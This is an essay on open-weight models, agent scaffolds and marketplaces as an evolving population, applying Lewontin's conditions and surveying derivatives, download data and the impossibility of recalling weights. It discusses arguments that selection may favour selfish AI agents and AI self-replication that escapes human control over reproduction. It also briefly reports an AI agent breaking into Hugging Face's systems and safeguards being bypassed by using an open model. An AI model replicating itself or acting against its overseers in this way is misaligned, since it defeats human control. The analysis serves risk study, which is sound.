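# Open-weight models, public code and agent marketplaces as an environment in which AI systems are copied, varied and selected

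## Weights, code and agents, and the three conditions for evolution

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run and change. Developers train these models further, combine them, compress them to fit cheaper hardware and wrap them in software that can carry out tasks. Many then publish the result for others to build on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the best-known website for exchanging them. Similar exchanges exist for the code that turns a model into an agent and, more recently, for finished agents.

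Some AI researchers and evolutionary biologists think this copying could give rise to an evolving population. The copies differ from one another, they resemble their originals, and some spread much further than others. Biologists usually treat these three conditions as enough for evolution by natural selection. The claim that AI systems will therefore evolve in directions nobody wants is separate and far more contested. Judging it requires knowing which files and programs people copy, and stating the conditions exactly.

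### Weights and access to them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program for combining them. The program converts a piece of text into numbers, combines these arithmetically with the list, and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The numbers in the list start out random, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them to make the fragment that actually came next in some human text more probable. When the developers stop training, they save the numbers, which are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned, which is why debates about openness often focus on them. Training is expensive, but its result is a file that can be copied exactly. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap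 memory stick.

Many companies keep that file private. They run the model on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text and receives text back. This lets the company alter the model, monitor how people use it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines such a model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that downstream users can use and modify it without restriction. Although users are technically able to do so, many open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads on Hugging Face, shows that such licences are becoming more common relative to fully permissive ones.

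"Open-source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", though people use the two loosely. Under the definition that the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, a developer must also release the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Many popular open-weight models would not meet this definition. The difference has limited effect on copying and changing models, because someone who wants to adapt a model needs its weights but can usually do without its training data. It matters more that publication is permanent, since a developer cannot recall released weights from the people who already hold them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

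### From a download to a marketplace listing

Suppose a developer wants an agent that handles refund requests for small online shops. For her base model, she downloads an open-weight model with eight billion weights from a model hub, a website that hosts models.

Before further training, the model writes fluent but generic replies. She uses a few thousand old refund conversations to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The training leaves the base model's file unchanged. The adapter might be a hundredth of that file's size, and it is useless without the base model.

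An adapter is one kind of derivative, meaning a model that someone has made from another model, and she had other options:

- A fine-tune is what she would have got by training the existing model further on her conversations, changing its own weights.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, in *Mergenetic*, note that this takes no additional training and that software for it runs on consumer graphics cards.
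- A quantization is a version that stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits instead of sixteen, her 16-gigabyte file would shrink to 4.

Distillation differs slightly from these because it transfers behaviour without transferring weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and API access to the original can be enough.

Derivatives can be modified again. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, about 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice, so the "base" that our developer fetched may already have been a modified model.

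So far she has a model that turns text into text. To issue a refund, the model needs a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a model that make it an agent. The scaffold sends the model standing instructions and the customer's message. If the model outputs a request to look up an order, the scaffold queries the shop's database, adds the answer to the text and runs the model again. The model may next output a request to pay the customer $30, which the scaffold passes to the payment service. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, and the scaffold may save notes as a memory for next time. The Singapore Consensus defines an agent by its abilities, as an AI that can plan towards goals, work through many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight.

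She gets this loop from a public project by making a fork, her own separately developed copy of the project's code. She adds a skill, a reusable package of instructions, for reading courier tracking pages. The original project required the shop owner to approve every payment, and she changes that setting so that payments under $50 go through without approval. Then she lists the package on an agent marketplace, a public catalogue from which shops can install it and other developers can take it apart.

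### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Lewontin wrote that while all three hold, the population will evolve.

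That last principle makes fitness itself the thing that offspring inherit, which is more than the argument needs. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. The version in common use, which Lewontin himself later gave, therefore asks for:

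1. Variation: members of the population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait.
3. Differential reproduction: individuals with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring.

Godfrey-Smith points out that heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations, so copying need not be faithful. Variation need not be random either, and can even be directed at exactly the problem the organism faces. Godfrey-Smith also does not exclude selection by people, since the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Lewontin drops the requirement of a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster.

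The three conditions can be met without a mind, and Lewontin's own example involves nothing alive. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. From equal starting amounts, twenty minutes at those rates would leave about 35 mutant molecules for each ordinary one. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. So molecules with no goals can adapt, and which ones are fittest depends entirely on what is in the tube. The RNA also had no copying machinery of its own and relied on the enzyme the experimenters supplied.

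### The conditions in the refund agent

Variation is the easiest of the three conditions to find. The adapter file, the courier skill and the edited payment setting are examples, as are the changes other developers have made in their own forks of the same project. Nearly all of this variation is deliberate, but it still counts under Godfrey-Smith's criteria. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, would call the process Lamarckian, their term for evolution in which individuals improve by learning and pass the improvement on. An adapter trained on last year's conversations and passed to next year's users is closer to that than to a chance mutation.

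Heredity comes from the files. Anyone who forks the listing gets identical base weights, the same adapter and the same $50 setting, and keeps them until somebody edits or replaces them. The setting can persist simply because nobody looks at it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that can be inherited in this way. Hugging Face also provides evidence on the comparative test. Laufer and colleagues found that models there overlap more in their traits when they belong to the same family. The traits whose drift they describe include licence, language coverage and documentation length, which are not direct measures of how a model behaves.

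Differential reproduction happens when shops install, and developers fork, some versions of the agent more than others. In an invented example, two listings are identical except that one asks for approval before paying a refund and the other does not. Shop owners find the second less of a nuisance and install it four times as often, and developers mostly fork whatever is popular. After a few rounds, most refund agents in circulation pay without asking. No one chose that outcome for the whole population, and no model was trying to bring it about. If the marketplace ranked agents with an approval step higher, selection would favor them instead, much as the resistant RNA lost its advantage in a clean tube.

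The biology fits the software less closely in some places. It is unclear whether an install, a running copy, or only a fork that someone goes on to develop should count as an offspring. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet one type takes over because it reproduces sooner. A count of forks without dates could therefore miss the selection. If shops abandon old agents while nobody makes new ones, the mix in use changes through culling, which he regards as part of the process but insufficient by itself.

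It is also an open question whether the individual is the base model, the adapter, the skill or the whole listing, since each can spread without the others. Lewontin's paper is mostly about this problem, and it describes a mould in which selection among particles inside the cell favours a mutant while selection among whole organisms works against it. Similarly, a skill could in principle spread from project to project because it is easy to copy, even if the agents that contain it do worse. Training belongs on another level, because it shapes one model and involves no population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) also separates training from selection among models. One set of its results concerns what the training objective rewards in a single model, and its results about competing lineages hold only under explicit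 extra assumptions of heredity, variation and selection.

### How the argument reached AI

The application of Lewontin's conditions to present-day AI comes largely from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, renamed heredity "retention" and argued that competition between companies and between states would favour AI agents that behave selfishly. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. He compares this to the liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, steers an ant up a blade of grass to be eaten.

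Hendrycks defines retention more broadly than textbooks define heredity. He requires only that each iteration resemble the one before, so even a model trained from scratch qualifies if its makers reuse an earlier design or dataset. One of the textbook formulations that Godfrey-Smith quotes requires entities to reproduce, and a critic could fairly say that Hendrycks, who uses web browsers as an example, has stretched the concept so far that almost any product line counts as evolving. The dispute hardly arises with open-weight models, because people copy the actual files.

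In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote about this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their abstract, available at The Living Library, they introduce the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and suggest that current trends may soon produce such systems. In what they call a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control over reproduction weakens.

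The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the danger is overstated, accepts the distinction and bases his argument on it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that undergoing some form of selection does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that whether they become so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Both sides can therefore agree that Lewontin's conditions hold. By Hendrycks's account, web browsers also meet these conditions, and people are not alarmed by them.

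### The baseline environment

The refund developer acts as a breeder until she publishes. She might train twenty adapters, score them on test conversations and keep one. After she publishes it, selection depends on thousands of shop owners, other developers and a ranking formula, each with different criteria, and she controls none of it. This is no longer quite a breeder scenario, but it isn't quite an ecosystem either, because people still carry out or authorise every copy and the marketplace can remove her listing.

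This middle state can be called the "baseline environment". It consists of the copying, changing and choosing that people and ordinary software already do with open weights, public code and marketplace agents, before any AI system sets up a working copy of itself. Such self-replication could be added to the baseline. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

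If the RNA experiment is a fair guide, selection can begin before that step. Spiegelman's molecules evolved even though they needed a supplied enzyme to copy them. In the baseline environment, people do the copying by clicking download buttons. Unlike an enzyme, a person can decline to click, or can read the payment setting first and change it back.

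## How models and agents are copied

Copying the refund agent could mean copying a stored file of weights, which does nothing until a computer loads it. It could also mean starting another running instance, which is a computer that holds the weights in memory and produces text. Or a shop could set up another deployed agent, the only one of the three that can pay refunds. A deployed agent combines access to a running instance with a scaffold, a login to the order database, an account with a payment service and any notes from earlier work.

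These copies differ greatly in cost, so the number of stored files is a poor guide to how many instances are running, and an even worse guide to how many agents have access to someone's money.

### Storing a model and running it

At four bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second transfers it in 28 seconds. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and transfers in about 67 minutes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026), a company blog post, reports that it has about 2.8 trillion weights and a download size of 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to transfer on the same connection.

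Running a model is harder because it generates text one fragment, or token, at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for each token. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second can read a 3.5-gigabyte file about 28 times a second, so it can produce at most about 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A fast disk might deliver 5 gigabytes per second, so reading a 500-gigabyte model from it would take 100 seconds for every token. In practice, a large model therefore has to be held in fast memory, which is the expensive part of running it.

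Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces how much data they read from memory. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, lists DeepSeek-R1 as having 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active at a time. At four bits per weight, it would read 18.5 gigabytes per token instead of 335. But the next token may need different weights, so a fast server still keeps all 335 gigabytes in memory.

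The table below uses illustrative round prices of two cents per gigabyte per month for cloud storage and $3 an hour to rent a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The figures for the two larger models assume whole servers of eight processors each.

| Model, at roughly 4 bits per weight | File size | Transfer at 1 gigabit/s | Storage per month | Hardware to run it | Rental per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
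| 7 billion weights | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | $0.07 | A laptop, or one processor | $0 to $2,190 |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | 67 minutes | $10 | 8 processors | $17,500 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | $31 | 24 processors | $52,600 |

On these assumptions, a month of running the trillion-weight model costs about 1,750 times as much as a month of storing it. Even if prices fell by half, running it would still cost far more than storing it. Someone with a 20-terabyte disk could store forty copies of the model but be unable to run even one at a useful speed. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), an analyst's commentary, calls a model "merely downloadable" if developers can't run it on the hardware they have.

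Hardware limits the number of agents less tightly, because many agents can share one running instance of a model. A server that has loaded the weights can work on many conversations at once, using each pass through the weights for all of them. A thousand shops could each deploy a refund agent with its own accounts and memory, while a single instance produces the text for all of them.

Compression also allows larger models to run on a laptop. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (lvwerra, 2026) lists a mid-2026 release with 27 billion weights at one bit each. Its file is 3.9 gigabytes, barely larger than that of the 7-billion-weight model above, and the model generates about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. Compression this severe can change what a model does, so a user would need to test the compressed version separately. Since June 2026, users of the model hub have also been able to filter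 its listings by whether a model fits a particular chip, according to Hugging Face's changelog (2026).

### Agents that rent their model

The refund developer could have used a closed model through an API instead of downloading an open-weight one. Her agent would then consist of the scaffold's code, some instructions, the courier skill and a settings file, perhaps a few hundred kilobytes that another shop could copy in less than a second. The shop would need its own accounts for orders and payments and its own API key, a password that tells the provider whom to bill, but no special hardware. This is the cheapest way to deploy a second agent because the shop pays only for the text it uses.

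However, the provider of a closed model can cut off access to it. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to the Japanese trade-press article *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (@IT, 2026). Companies that had built on the model lost access without warning. The ban on overseas access was brief (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). While it lasted, the shutdown would have stopped every agent that depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute, however many copies of the agent existed.

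A provider can also refuse particular kinds of work. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the staff then did the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. A provider's safeguards can block an attacker in the same way, and an attacker can also get around them by running an open-weight model.

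When a provider cuts off an agent's access to a model, the agent's files remain intact. The owner can often point the scaffold at a different model by changing a few lines of settings, although instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on who else can supply a similar model. If the agent rents an open-weight model, any company with the hardware can load the same weights and take over as host. Renting open-weight models is common. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of text going through open-weight models rose from about a third in late 2025 to over half by mid-2026, according to @IT.

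Running a model's weights locally doesn't make an agent fully independent. An agent that issues refunds still needs the payment service, which can close its account. The agent could then still write messages about refunds but couldn't pay them. For agents that handle money or other people's data, withdrawing access to these may be more practical than trying to control the model itself.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

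A model whose weights have been downloaded, unlike one behind an API, can run without an internet connection or any contact with its developer. Every exact copy works as well as the original, so deleting the original does not affect the copies. To recall a model, the developer would have to find everyone who had a copy, persuade or compel them to delete it, and confirm that no one had kept another.

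A developer can take down a model's download page, but other people can upload the file again. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, and users uploaded mirrors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A repository named after Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second, behind DeepSeek-R1, with 2.4% of downloads, and another with "archive" added to the name had 1.1%.

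People routinely repost models even when the originals haven't been withdrawn. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face hosts 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them. If Alibaba deleted its own pages, nearly all of these conversions would remain. Hugging Face could delete them, but only from its own servers, and other hubs such as ModelScope in China distribute many of the same models.

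Governments also have difficulty controlling copies of model weights. @IT reports that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and that companies have responded by forbidding staff to use the services while running the weights on their own machines. A government can block a service at its address, but enforcing a ban on possessing a 3.5-gigabyte file would require searching many laptops.

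Because released weights can't be recalled, their flaws are also harder to repair. If a provider discovers that its closed model gives dangerous advice, it can correct the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better file and hope that people switch. Many people and programs keep using the old one. According to The AI Wire, thirteen of the 25 repositories with the most downloads in 2026 date from 2022, and none date from 2026. One reason, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, is that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, automatically downloads the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code. The model's name is written into the test, so the downloads continue whether or not anyone wants its output.

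Most released models fade from attention. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) cites research finding that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. But a neglected model can come back into use, because anyone who kept the file can load it again.

### What download counts measure

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests one of certain designated files, such as a model's configuration file, so that a model split into fifty files isn't counted fifty times. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. Some "downloads" therefore transfer no weights. The count also includes automated requests and repeat visits.

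Download totals depend heavily on what the count excludes, as three figures of around two billion show. The Qwen figure comes from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as cited in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

| Source | Models and period | Counting method | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 851,000 models of all kinds, June 2020 to August 2025 | One per user per day; omits models with fewer than 200 downloads | 2.2 billion |
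| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Every request to the file host, minus unusual spikes in the data up to July 2025 | 2.04 billion |
| CCPIT | The Qwen family alone, 2026 up to the August report | Hugging Face's own figure | 2.045 billion |

Most of the difference between the two download counts probably comes from repeat requests by machines, so the counts don't show that Qwen matched five years of the whole hub in a little over half a year. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accounted for 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 per second, according to figures that theCUBE Research and The AI Wire both repeat. The model converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them, and it can't write text or serve as the model inside an agent.

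Lambert and Brand avoid that problem by counting only models that produce text. In their data, downloads grew sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Some of this growth may come from their method, because they removed unusual spikes only from the older data. Elsewhere in their report they give a total of over 3 billion for the same models, but the 2.04 billion figure matches the sum of their totals for China, the United States and Europe.

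Press reports differ on how long Alibaba's models took to reach 3 billion downloads. Rai reports more than 3 billion in six months. CCPIT, more plausibly, gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms and lists the 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 separately.

A small minority of models on Hugging Face receives most of the downloads. The company's August report, as summarized by The AI Wire, covers 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million in January. About 44,000 of these (1.5%) account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times since they were published. Hugging Face had passed 3 million public models by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest review.

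The concentration of downloads is less certain than these decimals suggest. The spring review attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the same percentage to the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks, and the spring figure appears to be a careless shortening of this one. The figures for the bottom of the ranking also disagree. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, but the August percentages imply only about 426,000 a year later. Lifetime totals can't fall, so either the two sources count different events or many repositories have disappeared. In either case, most uploads are copied very few times.

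Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. Hardware limits on copying could explain this gap, but automated tests also favour small models, and developers publish far more of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison of the ten leading models in each size class, which removes some of that distortion. In that comparison, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times the downloads of the median model above 100 billion.

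### From downloads to deployments

A download can lead to no deployment or to thousands. A student may only try the model for an evening. A company may download it once, copy it to every server it owns and never contact the hub again, which Lambert and Brand list among the reasons their count could be too low. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day with open models that it runs itself, according to @IT. The hub's statistics would not show the scale of that use.

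Surveys of developers come somewhat closer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the research firm SlashData asked developers who were adding AI features to their applications what they used. @IT reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Among teams using open models, 51% had reached a working product, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The gap was widest at large companies, so lack of money is unlikely to explain it. Mozilla blames the tools for operating open models and a lack of trust in the models themselves.

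Traffic on services such as OpenRouter measures use more directly, since it counts the text that models process. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects it as a main measure because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and its figures overrepresent models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. Lambert and Brand use it as a second source and find that it broadly agrees with downloads. Both views could be right, because a skewed sample can still show the correct trend. But OpenRouter's figures exclude models that people run privately, which are the copies that no provider can switch off.

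Researchers can look for some running models by scanning the internet for computers that respond like model servers. A scan finds only servers that their owners have left publicly accessible, deliberately or by mistake, so it misses any behind a firewall. Researchers also can't easily tell from a scan whether a server is running a busy agent or a forgotten experiment. None of these methods counts deployed agents, because a server may supply many agents or none.

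### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured lag of open models behind closed ones is a few months. Researchers usually estimate it by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached a similar one. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) quotes an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Hugging Face's review of 30 November gives two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网. If the lag were many years, the permanence of open releases would matter less, because the most capable agents would all depend on a provider that could stop them.

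Mozilla also made its own estimate using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means that at any given time closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

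The corresponding doubling time for open models was 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is uncertain because it relies on two fitted curves, and the gap has fluctuated on an older measure. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the gap between the best open and closed models shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 0.5% that August, then widened to 3.3% by March 2026, according to @IT. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, expects that open models won't keep up in every area. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he adds that it is very unclear when a stable balance will emerge.

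The gap between open and closed models also varies by task. In the March comparison, open models roughly matched closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge. They trailed mostly in reasoning, searching long documents and the multi-step work that agents do. A four-month lag on a broad index may therefore understate the lag for agents.

The four-month figure doesn't apply to models that fit on a laptop either. The open models closest to the frontier tend to be the largest, and Kimi K3 would need something like the 24 processors in the table above. Small firms can rent such a model from a host, but then they depend on a provider again, though one they can replace. In 2026, models with more than 70 billion weights made up 3% of the download volume that theCUBE Research cites. The models people copy most often are much weaker than the ones the four-month figure is based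 on.

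## How copies come to differ, and what they inherit

Selection can act only on copies that differ. Copies come to differ when people train a downloaded model further, attach an adapter to it, merge it with another model, compress it or use its outputs to train a different one. These methods preserve different parts of the original, so what a derivative inherits depends a good deal on how it was made.

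### Fine-tunes and adapters

Most of a language model's weights are entries in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and repeatedly multiplies that list by the matrices. Fine-tuning changes the weights. The training program takes an example, such as an old conversation about a refund, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the recorded reply more or less probable. It then adjusts each weight slightly to make the reply more probable and moves on to the next example.

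If W is a matrix in the base model, the corresponding matrix in the fine-tuned model is W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the small changes made during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model inherits so much because its training starts from W instead of from random numbers. It keeps the base model's French grammar, for example, unless the refund examples happen to disturb it.

An adapter restricts ΔW to the product of two much thinner matrices:

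W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix, 0.8% as many as W holds. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which its maker chooses.

The product BA is as large as W, so adding it can change every weight. But it can't change them independently. A reduces the incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B spreads those 16 back over 4,096 positions. In a refund adapter, one of the 16 might rise whenever a message mentions a late parcel, and B would then make words about couriers more probable. (Real adapters are rarely that easy to interpret.)

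Someone who keeps the adapter as a separate file can unload it and recover the base model exactly. But a developer can also add the adapter's update to the base weights once and save the result, W′, as an ordinary model. Users then can't tell from the file that an adapter was used, and they need a copy of the original weights to restore the old behaviour.

### Merges

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of two parents, entry by entry:

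W_merge = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

With α at 0.5, a weight of 0.54 in one parent and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.52. If both parents are fine-tunes of the same base W₀, with changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the formula becomes W₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂. The merge inherits the base at full strength and each parent's changes at partial strength. A half-and-half merge of a refund model and a model trained on Portuguese might still handle refunds in Portuguese, if half of each change is enough. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, a paper on predicting models' test scores from their ancestry, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) note that plain averaging can sometimes preserve or even improve performance in certain domains.

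The parents of a merged model usually need a shared base because the order of a model's internal units is arbitrary. Suppose unit 7 in one model responds to dates and unit 12 to prices, while in an unrelated model unit 7 responds to prices and unit 12 to dates. Both models work because each model's later layers fit its own arrangement. Averaging the models produces two units that respond weakly to both dates and prices, followed by layers that fit neither arrangement. With thousands of units in every layer, two models trained from different random starts will almost never line up by chance. Fine-tunes of one base mostly keep its arrangement, so their units mostly line up.

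*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compares merging to sexual reproduction, since a merge joins two or more lines of descent. The comparison fits ancestry but not how traits are inherited. In sexual recombination, a child receives each gene whole from one parent or the other, whereas an averaged merge blends the parents' weights. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin in 1867, before biologists knew about genes, that blending would dilute any useful new trait. If members of a population pair up at random and are replaced by offspring that are the average of their parents, the variance in a trait halves each generation, and after ten generations less than 0.1% remains.

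People who merge models avoid most of this loss. The parent models stay online after the merge, and the maker chooses which ones to pair and how heavily to weight each. Some methods also copy whole layers from one parent or the other, which is closer to what chromosomes do. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

### Quantization and distillation

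Quantization rounds a model's weights to a limited set of values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so a program might restrict a group of weights to the values from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.537 would then become 0.5. No weight within that range changes by more than 0.05, and repeating the same procedure on the same file gives the same result.

A light fine-tune mostly survives rounding to the nearest 0.1, though in a coarser form. Some individual changes are lost: if training moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both versions round to 0.5. But across millions of weights, a shift of 0.02 carries about one in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the average shift is still about 0.02. Which weights carry the change depends partly on the values they happened to have before fine-tuning, which is one reason a compressed fine-tune needs its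 own tests.

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different design. What it learns depends on the questions the developer asked the teacher, so if they were all about refunds, the student inherits little of the teacher's skill in chemistry.

### A family tree from declared parents

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* is the largest attempt so far to follow these changes across generations. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including licence, language and task. The metadata can also contain a tag in which the uploader names the model's parent and says whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization. The researchers used these tags to link models to their declared parents and build family trees.

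One small tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. The base has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants, but the tree still reaches five generations. Across trees generally, adapters and quantizations seldom become parents. Many large trees are broad and shallow, with most derivatives made directly from the base, but a few lines run to nearly 40 generations.

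The researchers measured resemblance only among fine-tunes. They left out merges because a merge has more than one parent, and adapters and quantizations because so few of them have descendants. They converted each model's metadata into a list of term frequencies, giving rare terms more weight, and compared the lists. They found a general family resemblance, and close relatives mostly resembled each other more than distant ones did. Both results broadly held when they compared the text of model cards, the documents in which uploaders describe their models, and when they used two other measures of similarity.

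Laufer and colleagues found that siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. Random mutations would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would drift from the parent separately. They infer that fine-tunes of the same model tend to differ from it in similar ways.

A rough calculation shows that the finding must come from features that most fine-tunes of a given parent change in the same way. Suppose every child changes some trait with probability p, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − p. Two siblings match if both changed or neither did, so their probability of matching is p² + (1 − p)². Siblings match more often than parent and child only when p is above one half. At p = 0.15, siblings would match 74.5% of the time, against 85% for parent and child.

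Some of those features may only reflect record-keeping. All the declared fine-tunes of one Qwen model carry a tag naming it as their parent, which the Qwen model itself does not carry. Unless the researchers removed such tags before comparing models, the tags alone would make siblings look alike. Training software that fills in a standard model card would have a similar effect. Large families also dominate the comparison, because a model with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings, while a model with two children supplies one.

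### Drift in licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues also used the trees to study which way individual traits change. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs (roughly 48,000), the child's licence differed from its parent's. For each pair of common licences, they checked which direction of change was more frequent. They then looked for an ordering of 20 licences that matched as many of these directions as possible, and the best one matched 132 of 140.

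The licences near the start of that ordering are mostly restrictive ones that companies write for their own models, such as Google's for Gemma and Meta's for Llama. More permissive licences like Apache 2.0 come later, as do "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. The Gemma licence forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the licences that most often replace it, contain no such terms.

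Changing the label doesn't release anyone from the original agreement, so many of these uploads may breach it. The researchers suggest that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Uploaders could also produce much the same pattern by picking a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

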